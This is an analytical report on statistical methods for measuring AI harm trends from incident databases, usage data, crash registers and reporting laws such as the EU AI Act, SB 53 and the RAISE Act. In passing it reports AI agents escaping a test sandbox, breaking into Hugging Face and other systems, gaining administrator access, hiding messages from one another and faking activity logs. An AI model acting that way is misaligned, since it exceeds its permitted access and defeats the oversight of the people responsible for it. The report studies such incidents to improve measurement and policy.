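- OpenAI's figures on notices received and content removed under the EU's Digital Services Act, and on material it reported to the American clearing house for child exploitation
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and on reports to the same clearing house
- American-centred data on lawsuits over generative or other leading AI systems, 173 of them filed from 2023 to 2025

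The report divides each series by its 2023 value, where one exists, and averages the results. A usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, messages sent to ChatGPT, tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and enterprise spending in the same way, with spending counted twice to balance the consumer figures.

From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew by a factor of 3.77 and the usage index by a factor of 19.26. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell to 3.77 / 19.26 = 19.6% of their starting level. In the report's recalculations with one series left out, this ratio ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its starting level. Across all variants with one or two series left out, it fell in 44 of 45. The exception excluded both the AIID and the lawsuits, which left only company figures that mostly lack data for 2023.

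The report lists several weaknesses. The index has only three annual data points, too few to establish a statistical trend. It mixes harms that happened, attempts that a company blocked, and allegations in court. Company figures rise when a company spends more on detection, and lawsuits rise when lawyers find a promising kind of case. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of usage, because reasoning models use many more tokens per answer and Google's count includes the AI in its search engine.

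The most damaging admission is that public attention inflates the AIID's count while growing familiarity makes it miss more incidents. According to the report, the second effect probably "heavily dominates". If so, the ratio fell partly because a smaller share of incidents was recorded. For harm per use to have stayed level, the probability of recording an incident would have had to drop to about a fifth of its starting level in two years. Familiarity alone seems unlikely to explain so large a drop, particularly as company figures don't depend on journalists. A smaller drop is easy to believe, though. If the probability had halved, harm per use would have fallen to 39% of its starting level instead of 20%.

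The one comparison that uses a single company's figures for both parts of the ratio shows much less improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level. More spending on detection could be hiding a larger improvement. I would not put much weight on either comparison's figure, and the two match only in direction.

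Even on the optimistic reading, total harm rises. If use grows 19-fold and harm per use falls to a fifth, total harm still almost quadruples. A company choosing between two chatbots cares about harm per use, while a government that pays for hospitals and fraud investigators cares about the total.

### The category whose reporting grows fastest

Incident counts can be used to compare the growth of two categories if the probability of recording an incident changes by the same factor in both. If journalists become twice as likely to report both misuse and accidents, this doubles both counts and leaves their ratio unchanged. If the probability rises faster for one category, that category will appear to grow faster relative to the other than it really did.

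Booth reports an eightfold rise since 2022 in incidents involving malicious actors, which may be an example of this. The AIID's total roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, from about 93 to 362, so the share involving malicious actors about doubled.

Suppose misuse and accidents both grew fourfold. If misuse became twice as likely to be recorded over those years and accidents half as likely, the database would show an eightfold rise in misuse and a twofold rise in accidents. Misuse could be recorded more often because deepfake stories are popular, and accidents less often because they no longer surprise anyone. Nobody has measured either change, but both are plausible.

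A low starting point may also exaggerate the eightfold figure. RockCyber, a consultancy, cites an analysis of the AIID's journalism that attributes a dip in 2022 to a limit on collection. If editors caught only two thirds of the misuse cases they would have caught in a normal year, the real growth would be about 5.3-fold. But a general shortage of editors would have lowered the accident count too, so the shortage would affect the size of the rise more than the doubling of the share.

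Differences in reporting speed can skew the latest year's counts in the same direction. For deepfakes since 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day between the event and a report. For self-driving incidents, the mean delay was 170 days. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a few very late reports can raise the mean. Still, if incidents in a category take months to be reported, last year's count for that category will grow as the late reports arrive.

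Abraham and colleagues also tried to adjust the deepfake series for public attention and the availability of tools, using Google searches for "deepfake" and the popularity of face-swapping software on GitHub. The adjusted signal stepped up once, in March 2022, then stayed nearly level for 43 months while the raw counts surged. This fits the view that most of the later growth in the counts came from more tools and more attention. But the adjustment may remove too much, because a wave of scams leads people to search for "deepfake". GitHub popularity is also only a rough guide to what fraudsters use, since it measures what programmers bookmark.

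Reporting is very unlikely to explain the whole eightfold rise. If it did, the probability of an incident being recorded would have had to grow eightfold while misuse stayed flat, even as cheap tools for cloning voices and faces became widely available. Misuse almost certainly increased. The claim that it grew twice as fast as other AI harms is much weaker, because a moderate shift in attention toward misuse would be enough to produce that difference.

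The 2026 searches will probably push the figure up further, because fact-checkers spend much of their time on fake videos, and an editor who goes through their archives will mostly find misuse. The searches came after Booth's article, so they can't explain his number.

Autonomous harm could be the next category to surge. Atherton's summer roundup stops at incident 1618, so several developments with AI agents from late July will appear in the following edition. Part of any jump in that edition will therefore result from the timing of the cutoff.

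## Can statistics correct the biases?

Researchers in other fields have ways to estimate what their records miss. Epidemiologists divide cases of a disease by the number of people who could have caught it. In the formula for recorded counts, R = E × h × q, this method estimates changes in h, the harm per use. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake from how often they catch the same fish twice. This method and several others estimate the true number of events, or q, the chance that a database records one. All of these methods need information that incident databases don't contain, and for most AI harms nobody has collected it.

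### Dividing harm by exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a procedure for telling whether a harm is growing faster than the activity that causes it. The analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. "Are chatbots getting more dangerous?" specifies none of these. Writing these details down lets two analysts who reach different answers see where their choices differed.

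Next, the analyst estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. The method sorts the evidence for each estimate into four tiers:

- Tier 1 is a direct reading from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
- Tier 2 is an estimate that combines partial sources. Incident databases supply a minimum, since true harm can't be lower than recorded harm.
- Tier 3 is a plausible range from experts.
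- Tier 4 is abstention, for when the experts can't agree or their range spans more than two orders of magnitude.

The result gets the confidence level of the weaker of the two estimates. The analyst then compares how fast harm and exposure grew and picks one of four labels.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

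The labels indicate direction but not size. A harm can be labeled "mitigating" while its total is rising, as long as exposure rises faster.

Each estimate also gets an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. A program draws many random values from these ranges and calculates a weight for each label. When a trend is nearly flat or its direction is doubtful, the weight goes to a fifth label, "unclassifiable".

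*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also divides incidents by use, but it pools blocked accounts, lawsuits and news stories in one index. A monitoring question is about a single harm, which makes the result easier to check.

### Chatbots and self-harm, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues' main worked example is about conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event to count is a reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, with 2024 and 2025 as the two periods.

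No source counts chatbot conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the researchers built a tier 2 estimate. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled up to all chatbots using shares of web traffic, and counted 18% of the total as American. That gave about 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have such conversations. Applying that rate to each week gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

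OpenAI had also published how often its models gave undesired answers in test conversations about self-harm. Based on these figures, the researchers assumed that 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying these rates by the number of conversations gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
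|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share of conversations with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Entries per million harmful conversations | 0.8 | 3 | × 3.6 |

The AIID alone shows a sixfold rise. On these estimates, use tripled, the share of conversations that were harmful fell to a little over half its earlier level, and harmful conversations became 3.6 times as likely to produce an entry. Multiplied together, these changes account for the sixfold rise. The 3.6 figure is rough because only six of the 12 entries for 2025 concern individual cases. Counting only those six, entries per harmful conversation rose 1.8-fold.

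Mengesha and colleagues label the case "mitigating". Their paper gives the change in harm per conversation as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the fraction is inverted, since 3/1.7 is about 1.8. The correct fraction, 1.7/3, is about 0.57, or 0.56 with less rounding. The error doesn't affect the label.

The researchers calculated harm by multiplying conversations by OpenAI's rate of undesired replies, so dividing harm by conversations returns that rate. The 60% for 2024 is the rate they entered. The 33% for 2025 is the average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of users in each month. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore OpenAI's own test result applied to the whole industry.

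OpenAI chose "challenging" conversations for its tests, so ordinary ones probably went better in both years. If the tests exaggerate failure by the same factor each year, the ratio is still right. There is no figure for models older than GPT-4o, so the rate for early 2024 is a guess. Extending the results to other companies is also doubtful, particularly for companion apps, which designers build to agree with their users. The largest, Character.AI, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025.

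The label would still hold under a more pessimistic version of the last assumption. If OpenAI's rivals handled 35% of the conversations in 2025 and did not improve at all, the harmful share for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%, and harm per conversation would have fallen by 29% instead of 44%. The label would be wrong only if the rivals had become considerably worse, or if OpenAI's tests had overstated its progress.

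The researchers' program gives "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. It assumes an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, and draws all four estimates independently. With these settings, harm per conversation could have fallen by about 80% or risen by about 70%. But an error in the number of users would raise or lower harm and exposure together and mostly cancel out of the ratio of harm to exposure. The real uncertainty is in the rates of undesired replies, which the program does not treat separately.

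Annual totals also hide changes within 2025. Calculated month by month, and assuming the number of users grew linearly, the same inputs give about 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, 650,000 in July 2025 and 130,000 again in December 2025. On these figures, harm rose about fivefold and then returned to its starting level, while the yearly comparison shows only a 1.7-fold rise. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a period.

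The AIID contributes very little to this result. The script that searches it should not report a trend if either period has fewer than three matches, and 2024 has only two. The script's language model estimated that the 12 entries for 2025 involve between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all of these cases come from two composite stories, one about OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. A minimum that includes an estimate from the same company isn't much of an independent check.

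### Why attacks and scams came out unclassifiable

The same researchers asked how many large financial firms suffered data breaches through AI-enabled cyberattacks in the years to October 2024 and October 2025. In the telecoms company Verizon's annual count, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while those across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. About 70% of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, so the fall among large firms may be noise. No source reports how many of the attackers used AI.

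Exposure is even harder to estimate. It would be the number of attempted attacks, including those that failed or went unnoticed. Attackers don't publish this number, and firms can't count attempts they missed. The researchers abstained because neither trend was established.

The method failed on deepfake investment scams for a slightly different reason. Complaints of investment fraud to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only the 2025 report counts those that mention AI, about 4,400. The number of scam attempts almost certainly rose as well, but nobody knows whether it rose faster than the number of victims. If attempts grew tenfold while victims tripled, people are getting better at spotting fakes, but if attempts only doubled, the fakes are getting better. Mengesha and colleagues think the first case is more likely, but they did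 not assign a label based on that hunch.

Exposure adjustment therefore works best for accidents with products whose makers publish usage figures. It works badly for misuse, because people who misuse AI hide their use. It also fails for some accidents, such as wrongful arrests after false face matches. The useful denominator there is the number of face searches, but the state and local police forces that run most of them publish no total.

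For autonomous harm, the denominator would be the number of tasks agents carried out or the hours they ran. Developers have these numbers. Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006 is a rate of this kind, but it describes one company's cybersecurity tests and can't represent how customers use agents.

### Estimating a total from the overlap of two lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many events a database missed, which exposure adjustment does not do. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches and marks some, releases them, and later takes a second catch. If 30% of the second catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about 30% of the fish in the lake. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that researchers have used the same reasoning to estimate how many faults remain in a large piece of software.

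With n₁ items on one list, n₂ on another and m on both, the simplest version, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

If two databases cover the same year and hold 60 and 80 events, with 24 events in both, the estimated total is 60 × 80 / 24 = 200. Together the databases hold 60 + 80 − 24 = 116 different events, so an estimated 84 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that every event is equally likely to get onto a list, and that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. Neither assumption holds for AI incidents. Suppose 1,000 events occurred, but journalists would only write about 200 of them. If one database catches 30% of the newsworthy events and the other catches 40%, they will hold 60 and 80 events, with 24 in common. The calculation then gives 60 × 80 / 24 = 200. The other 800 events don't affect any of these numbers, so the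 calculation estimates the number of newsworthy events, not the total.

A more general formula shows how bad the error can get. If p₁ and p₂ are an event's chances of getting onto each list, the estimate comes out at roughly

N × (average of p₁ × average of p₂) / (average of p₁ × p₂)

In the example, the two databases' chances of catching an event average 6% and 8% over all 1,000 events, and the product of the two chances averages 2.4%. The estimate is therefore 1,000 × 0.06 × 0.08 / 0.024 = 200. It will be too low whenever the two databases tend to catch the same events. Giving the quiet events a small chance of getting in doesn't help much. With chances of 1% and 2% for the 800 quiet events, the databases would hold about 68 and 96 events, and the estimate would rise only to 270.

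Analysts can sort events into groups by how visible they are and estimate each group separately. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) does this for deaths at sea, using records of which of several reporting systems reported each incident. For the 800 quiet events, with lists of 8 and 16, the formula would give the right total only if the lists shared exactly 0.16 events, which is the average overlap but impossible in any one year because an overlap is a whole number. In about 85% of years the lists would share no events, and the formula would divide by zero.

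Estimates of autonomous harm have the same problem. If one database held five cases and another held four, one shared case would imply 20 events in total, and two shared cases would imply 10. An editor could therefore halve the estimate by deciding that two entries describe the same deletion.

Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If software recognised only 12 of the 24 shared events in the earlier example, the estimate would double to 400. AIM often splits one event into several entries, so anyone using it for this purpose would first have to merge them.

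Shared sources are the most basic obstacle to estimating missed incidents by comparing databases. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM draw on substantially overlapping sources, and both depend on the press. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which merges many countries' records of aviation accidents, describes a more extreme case. Its compilers planned to estimate the accidents it missed by comparing it with two worldwide collections. They abandoned the plan because the corpus already included both collections, so they would have been comparing the data with itself. More complicated models can allow for some dependence between separate lists, but they can't solve the problem when one list contains the other.

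A researcher who wanted to try capture-recapture on a merged collection of AI incidents would need to know which incidents appeared in more than one database, and removing duplicates can erase that information. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates from their collection of child-related incidents and counted each incident under a single database, so their figures don't show how many appeared in two.

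The method would be more promising with lists compiled in different ways. For misuse, researchers could compare the scams that banks record with those that police record, though many victims who tell one also tell the other. For autonomous harm, they could compare the break-ins that victims detected with those that developers found in their own logs. That second comparison would have been unsound in the summer of 2026, because a victim's report led OpenAI and then Anthropic to check their logs.

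### Weighting entries by their chance of being recorded

If researchers know the probability q that a kind of event is recorded, they can correct for it by counting each entry as 1/q events. At a recording probability of 5%, each entry counts as 20 events. In the invented table of 1,000 harmful events that introduced the recording formula, 30 recorded cases of misuse at 5% become 600, nine accidents at 3% become 300, and one case of autonomous harm at 1% becomes 100. The weights recover the true numbers exactly, but only because the example supplied the probabilities.

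In practice, estimating q requires an audit that checks what share of events in a random sample from company logs or court files appear in the database. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that working with the organisations that run the systems is the most direct way to get such data.

The audit must be large because q is small. If it samples 500 events and finds five of them (1%) in the database, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3% through chance alone. Each entry could then represent as few as 43 events or as many as 300.

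Fraud complaints can be weighted to estimate the number of victims. Mengesha and colleagues cite American survey research in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024, and 62,000 in 2025, about a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Multiplying by 20 gives about 850,000 and 1.24 million victims. But the surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and cover all kinds of consumer fraud, and someone who has lost their savings is surely more likely to complain than someone who has lost a small amount. At a complaint rate of 15%, the totals would be 280,000 and 410,000.

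Weights also go out of date. In the self-harm case, each AIID entry for 2024 stood for 1.2 million harmful conversations. Applying that weight to the 12 entries for 2025 would give 14.4 million, more than three times the estimate of 4 million, because chatbots had become a bigger news story by then. When one entry stands for over a million events, the entries also provide almost no information about the total.

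Even a correct weight fixes only the number of events. Entries tend to describe the conspicuous members of a category, so weighting them gives the right total but overstates the share of conspicuous events. For example, if ten recorded robotaxi crashes all involved injuries, a weight of 50 would imply 500 crashes with injuries, even if most of the unrecorded crashes only scraped a bumper. Separate weights for severe and minor events would help if the severity labels were reliable. Abraham and colleagues found that one set of labels for 75 vehicle incidents in the AIID marked none as "severe", although the incidents include known deaths.

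Weighting cannot correct for kinds of events that never get recorded, because zero entries multiplied by any weight is still zero. It therefore won't work for autonomous events that stay on a developer's servers. It could help with misuse and with accidents in consumer products, where surveys and random samples of conversations could supply the audit.

### Checking the record against compulsory crash reports

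Road vehicles are the one area of AI with something like a full register of incidents. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving self-driving cars and "Level 2" cars, which steer and brake while a human driver supervises. The requirement applies whether or not the press covers a crash.

According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the register contained more than 2,400 crashes of cars with driver assistance and nearly 340 of automated cars between July 2021 and November 2023. Abraham and colleagues counted 39 vehicle incidents added to the AIID in the four years to November 2024. At that rate, the AIID would have gained roughly 24 in the 29 months that the register's figures cover, or about 1% of the number of crashes in the register. Even if all 24 had involved automated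 cars, they would equal only 7% of the register's automated-car crashes.

This is a rough comparison. The AIID's vehicle entries include incidents outside the United States, near misses and software faults, so the true share of crashes it recorded should be lower. But the register includes crashes that the AIID should leave out. A company must report a qualifying crash if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of it, so a robotaxi that another driver hits while it waits at a red light can count. An AIID editor would ask whether the system helped to cause the harm. Removing such crashes from the register would raise the share that the AIID recorded.

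If journalists covered a steady 1% of crashes, the AIID would still give a fair picture of the trend. Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID with California's separate register and found only a weak correlation, which suggests that coverage is not steady. They also sorted each month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion", once using the AIID's figures and once using California's. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.06). The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper counts 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, a span of 74 months.

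The two records can move in opposite directions. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell to almost nothing in California's register, while the AIID's count rose over the following six months because the press was still covering the story. The rise was not statistically significant, but a policymaker relying on the AIID could have concluded that the suspension had made things worse.

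The federal register has biases of its own. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) describes a field in it that records how the company first heard of the crash, for example through the car's data link, a complaint or the police. A company whose cars transmit crash data will learn of crashes that a company relying on complaints misses, so the better-informed company looks worse. Most of the Level 2 reports concern Tesla. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this to the size of Tesla's fleet, though the cars' data links may also contribute.

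The totals can also vary with the version of the data. Several companies may report the same crash, and a company may file again when it learns more. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) notes that the reporting rules differ between automated and Level 2 cars and that the records are continually corrected. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* uses 2,703 rows up to July 2024, fewer than the 2,740 or so crashes that the other study gives for a period ending eight months earlier. The register is also incomplete. *SAVeD* (2025), a collection of drivers' videos, was created partly because crash reports contain little about near misses and omit some minor crashes.

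Finally, the register has no measure of miles driven, so its counts mix a system's behaviour with the scale and conditions of its use, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns. Mengesha and colleagues added mileage estimates. Reported crashes of automated cars rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while miles rose from an estimated 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The 2025 rate depends on the share of all miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis, which the researchers estimated by averaging Waymo's 49% of the industry's total miles as of May 2025 with its 68% of crash reports, which is only a stand-in for miles. Using either figure alone gives between 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, still below the 2024 rate.

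Exposure adjustment thus gives its firmest results where a register supplies the harm data, and here the program gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%. But the register helps only with crashes, which are sudden, visible and often insured, so the AIID probably catches a larger share of them than of errors in credit scoring or hospital software. If anything, 1% is an optimistic estimate of the share it catches of accidents in general.

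The AIID had 21 matches for deepfake investment scams against Americans in 2025, while the FBI received about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI. That is about one entry for every 210 complaints, and most victims never complain. The comparison is weak because some entries cover many victims and some complaints may only mention a fake "AI trading" product. Still, these numbers don't support the idea that the AIID records misuse more fully than accidents. Misuse may dominate the database because it is so common.

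### Setting bounds instead of guessing

When nobody can measure the probability that an event is recorded, an analyst can still check which answers the data rule out. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests doing this for the AIID with a method from the economist Charles Manski. The method assumes nothing about the missing events and reports the full range of possible results.

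If a database records a fraction r of all events and a category makes up a share s of its entries, the category's share of all events is at least r × s (if none of the missing events belong to it) and at most r × s + (1 − r) (if all of them do). For example, when a database records half of all events and a category makes up 10% of its entries, the category's true share is between 5% and 55%. The range is always as wide as the unrecorded fraction, so for a database that records 1% of events, it spans 99 percentage points.

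A narrower range requires an assumption. The MIT labels put at most eight of 988 AIID incidents in the subdomain closest to autonomous harm. Suppose all eight belong there and the AIID records between 0.1% and 10% of such events. To turn the estimated number of these events into a share of all events, suppose also that the AIID records 4% of everything else, so the other 980 entries represent 24,500 events.

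| Recording probability for autonomous harm | Autonomous events | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 800 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 25% |

The same eight entries are consistent with autonomous harm being a tiny share of all AI harm or a quarter of it. The 4% is also an invented figure. If the recording probability for the other events could also lie anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, the share could be as low as 0.01% or as high as 45%. Chance widens the range for the number of autonomous events further, to between about 35 and 16,000, because a category that averages four entries, or 15, will sometimes produce eight.

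A database that records no autonomous cases in a year still puts an upper bound on how many occurred. The average number recorded per year is probably no higher than three, since an average of three would produce an empty year only 5% of the time. If each event has a 10% chance of being recorded, there could have been up to about 30 events, or up to 3,000 if the chance is 0.1%.

Another approach is to calculate how strong the bias would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The MIT breakdown has 283 incidents in the malicious-actors domain and at most eight in the autonomous subdomain, a ratio of at least 35 to one. For the two to be equally common in reality, the AIID would have to be at least 35 times as likely to record misuse as autonomous harm. That seems unlikely for agents that break into other companies, since the press eagerly reports such events. A difference that large is quite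 possible if autonomous harm includes everything that agents do on their developers' own servers, which has almost no chance of being recorded.

Bounds are therefore most useful for autonomous harm, where the other methods have too few cases or no denominator. They also show how much an audit could narrow the estimate. If developers opened a random sample of their logs and auditors found that the AIID records between 1% and 5% of autonomous events, the eight entries would represent 160 to 800 events. Assuming the same 4% recording rate for everything else, the autonomous share would lie between 0.6% and 3%, compared with 0.3% to 25% before the audit.

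## Would compulsory reporting give better data?

An event normally gets into the AIID or AIM because a journalist chose to write about it. A reporting law instead requires companies to tell a public authority about every event that meets the law's definition, even if it isn't newsworthy. If they all complied, the recording probability would be high and steady for those events, so a rising count would mean that more of them were happening.

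The laws in force in December 2026 cover very few events. According to California officials, OpenAI did not have to report even its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

### What the law requires

The EU has two reporting duties, and California and New York have one each.

| | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the most capable models | Providers of the systems | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models |
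| What | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Public summary | Not required | Not required | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 |

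Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The exact deadlines come from a code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The developer then updates the AI Office every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55 on 2 August 2026.

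The EU's other reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, they must report incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or within ten after a death. This duty would cover hiring and lending, where news-based databases record very little. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 and August 2028, so the duty is unlikely to produce many reports before then.

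California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must report four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.
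- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

The deadline shortens to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every developer above the training threshold must report, but the penalty for failing to report, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

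The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the final version of the state's RAISE Act, uses the same four definitions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal inquiry doesn't postpone the deadline.

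There appears to be no official summary of the reports received yet. It is also unclear whether companies are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said so at a hearing on 10 August, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. She added that none of the companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed.

### The events of 2026 under these rules

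At the same hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold". Three of the four definitions clearly don't fit. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation, published in late August after Snow had spoken, found agents leaving each other secret messages and faking parts of their activity logs. To be reportable, the deception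 would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. A spokesperson for Snow's office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

In Europe, OpenAI notified the authorities, according to GovAI. The code's five-day category includes cyberattacks, so the event probably qualified there.

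The next table applies the rules to other events in this report. Apart from the California officials' answer on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the legal texts. They assume that each event falls within the territory the law covers.

| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No | Probably |
| Anthropic's and Google's models enter companies' systems during tests | No | Only if the breach counts as serious |
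| OpenAI's agents post on a German wiki | No | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's agents gain administrator access to its research cluster | Only if they deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk | Doubtful |
| A teenager dies by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT | No | Yes, if OpenAI reasonably suspects a causal link |
| A lender's model unlawfully disadvantages one ethnic group | No | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |

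California's definitions also leave out nearly all misuse. A catastrophic risk has to involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If a gang used a chatbot to steal $2 billion but directed every step itself, the developer would not have to report the theft.

### What a duty to report can't do

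A reporting law mainly affects disclosure, one of the six filters. It does little for detection, because the deadlines start only when the company learns of the event. Google knew about its models' break-ins for seven or eight weeks before confirming them publicly, so a duty to publish within 15 days would have made the confirmation come sooner. It would not have helped with Anthropic's earliest incident, which nobody at the company noticed for about three months.

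For example, the invented company in the section on confidentiality detected 200 cases of misuse and ten of autonomous harm, but published only 60 and two. If a law made it report everything it detected, the autonomous share would rise from 3% to 5%, but the true share is 9%. The law would remove the bias caused by the company choosing what to publish, but its data would still be biased by which cases it detects.

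A duty to report only what a company discovers can also discourage it from looking, since a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. The EU's code partly guards against this by requiring developers to track relevant information before anything goes wrong. SB 53 instead bars developers from punishing staff responsible for handling critical safety risks who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. This makes a serious internal event more likely to come out, but only if an employee has noticed it.

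### How aviation gets people to report their own mistakes

In American aviation, accident reports are compulsory, but many reports of smaller mistakes come through a voluntary scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration tried to run such a scheme itself in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976.

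A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts read it, contact the reporter if they need more detail, then remove the identifying information and send the reporter a dated receipt. If the FAA later pursues a pilot over the same event, the receipt protects the pilot from a fine or suspension. The protection applies only if the violation was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had not broken the rules in the previous five years. It does not cover crimes or accidents. The FAA can still find that a violation took place, and a passenger can still sue.

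NASA warns users of the database that the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is, because reports are voluntary and unverified. The immunity also biases the data. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a strong reason to file if a controller was watching, but little to gain if nobody saw the mistake. AI developers with similar protection would probably report the events most likely to come out anyway, such as break-ins with outside victims, more readily than incidents confined to their own servers.

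*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries along seven dimensions. The table applies those dimensions to SB 53 and the NASA scheme.

| Dimension | SB 53 | NASA's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Warning the authorities and holding developers to account | Learning from mistakes |
| Who reports to whom | Developers, and members of the public if they wish, to the state | Aviation staff to NASA |
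| Type of incident | Safety, and theft of model weights | Safety |
| How far the risk materialised | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Mostly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Compulsory for developers | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Known to the state | Removed after analysis |
| What happens next | Confidential review and a yearly summary | Safety alerts and a public database of anonymised reports |

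Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages the candour that learning requires. They suggest building separate systems for the two purposes.

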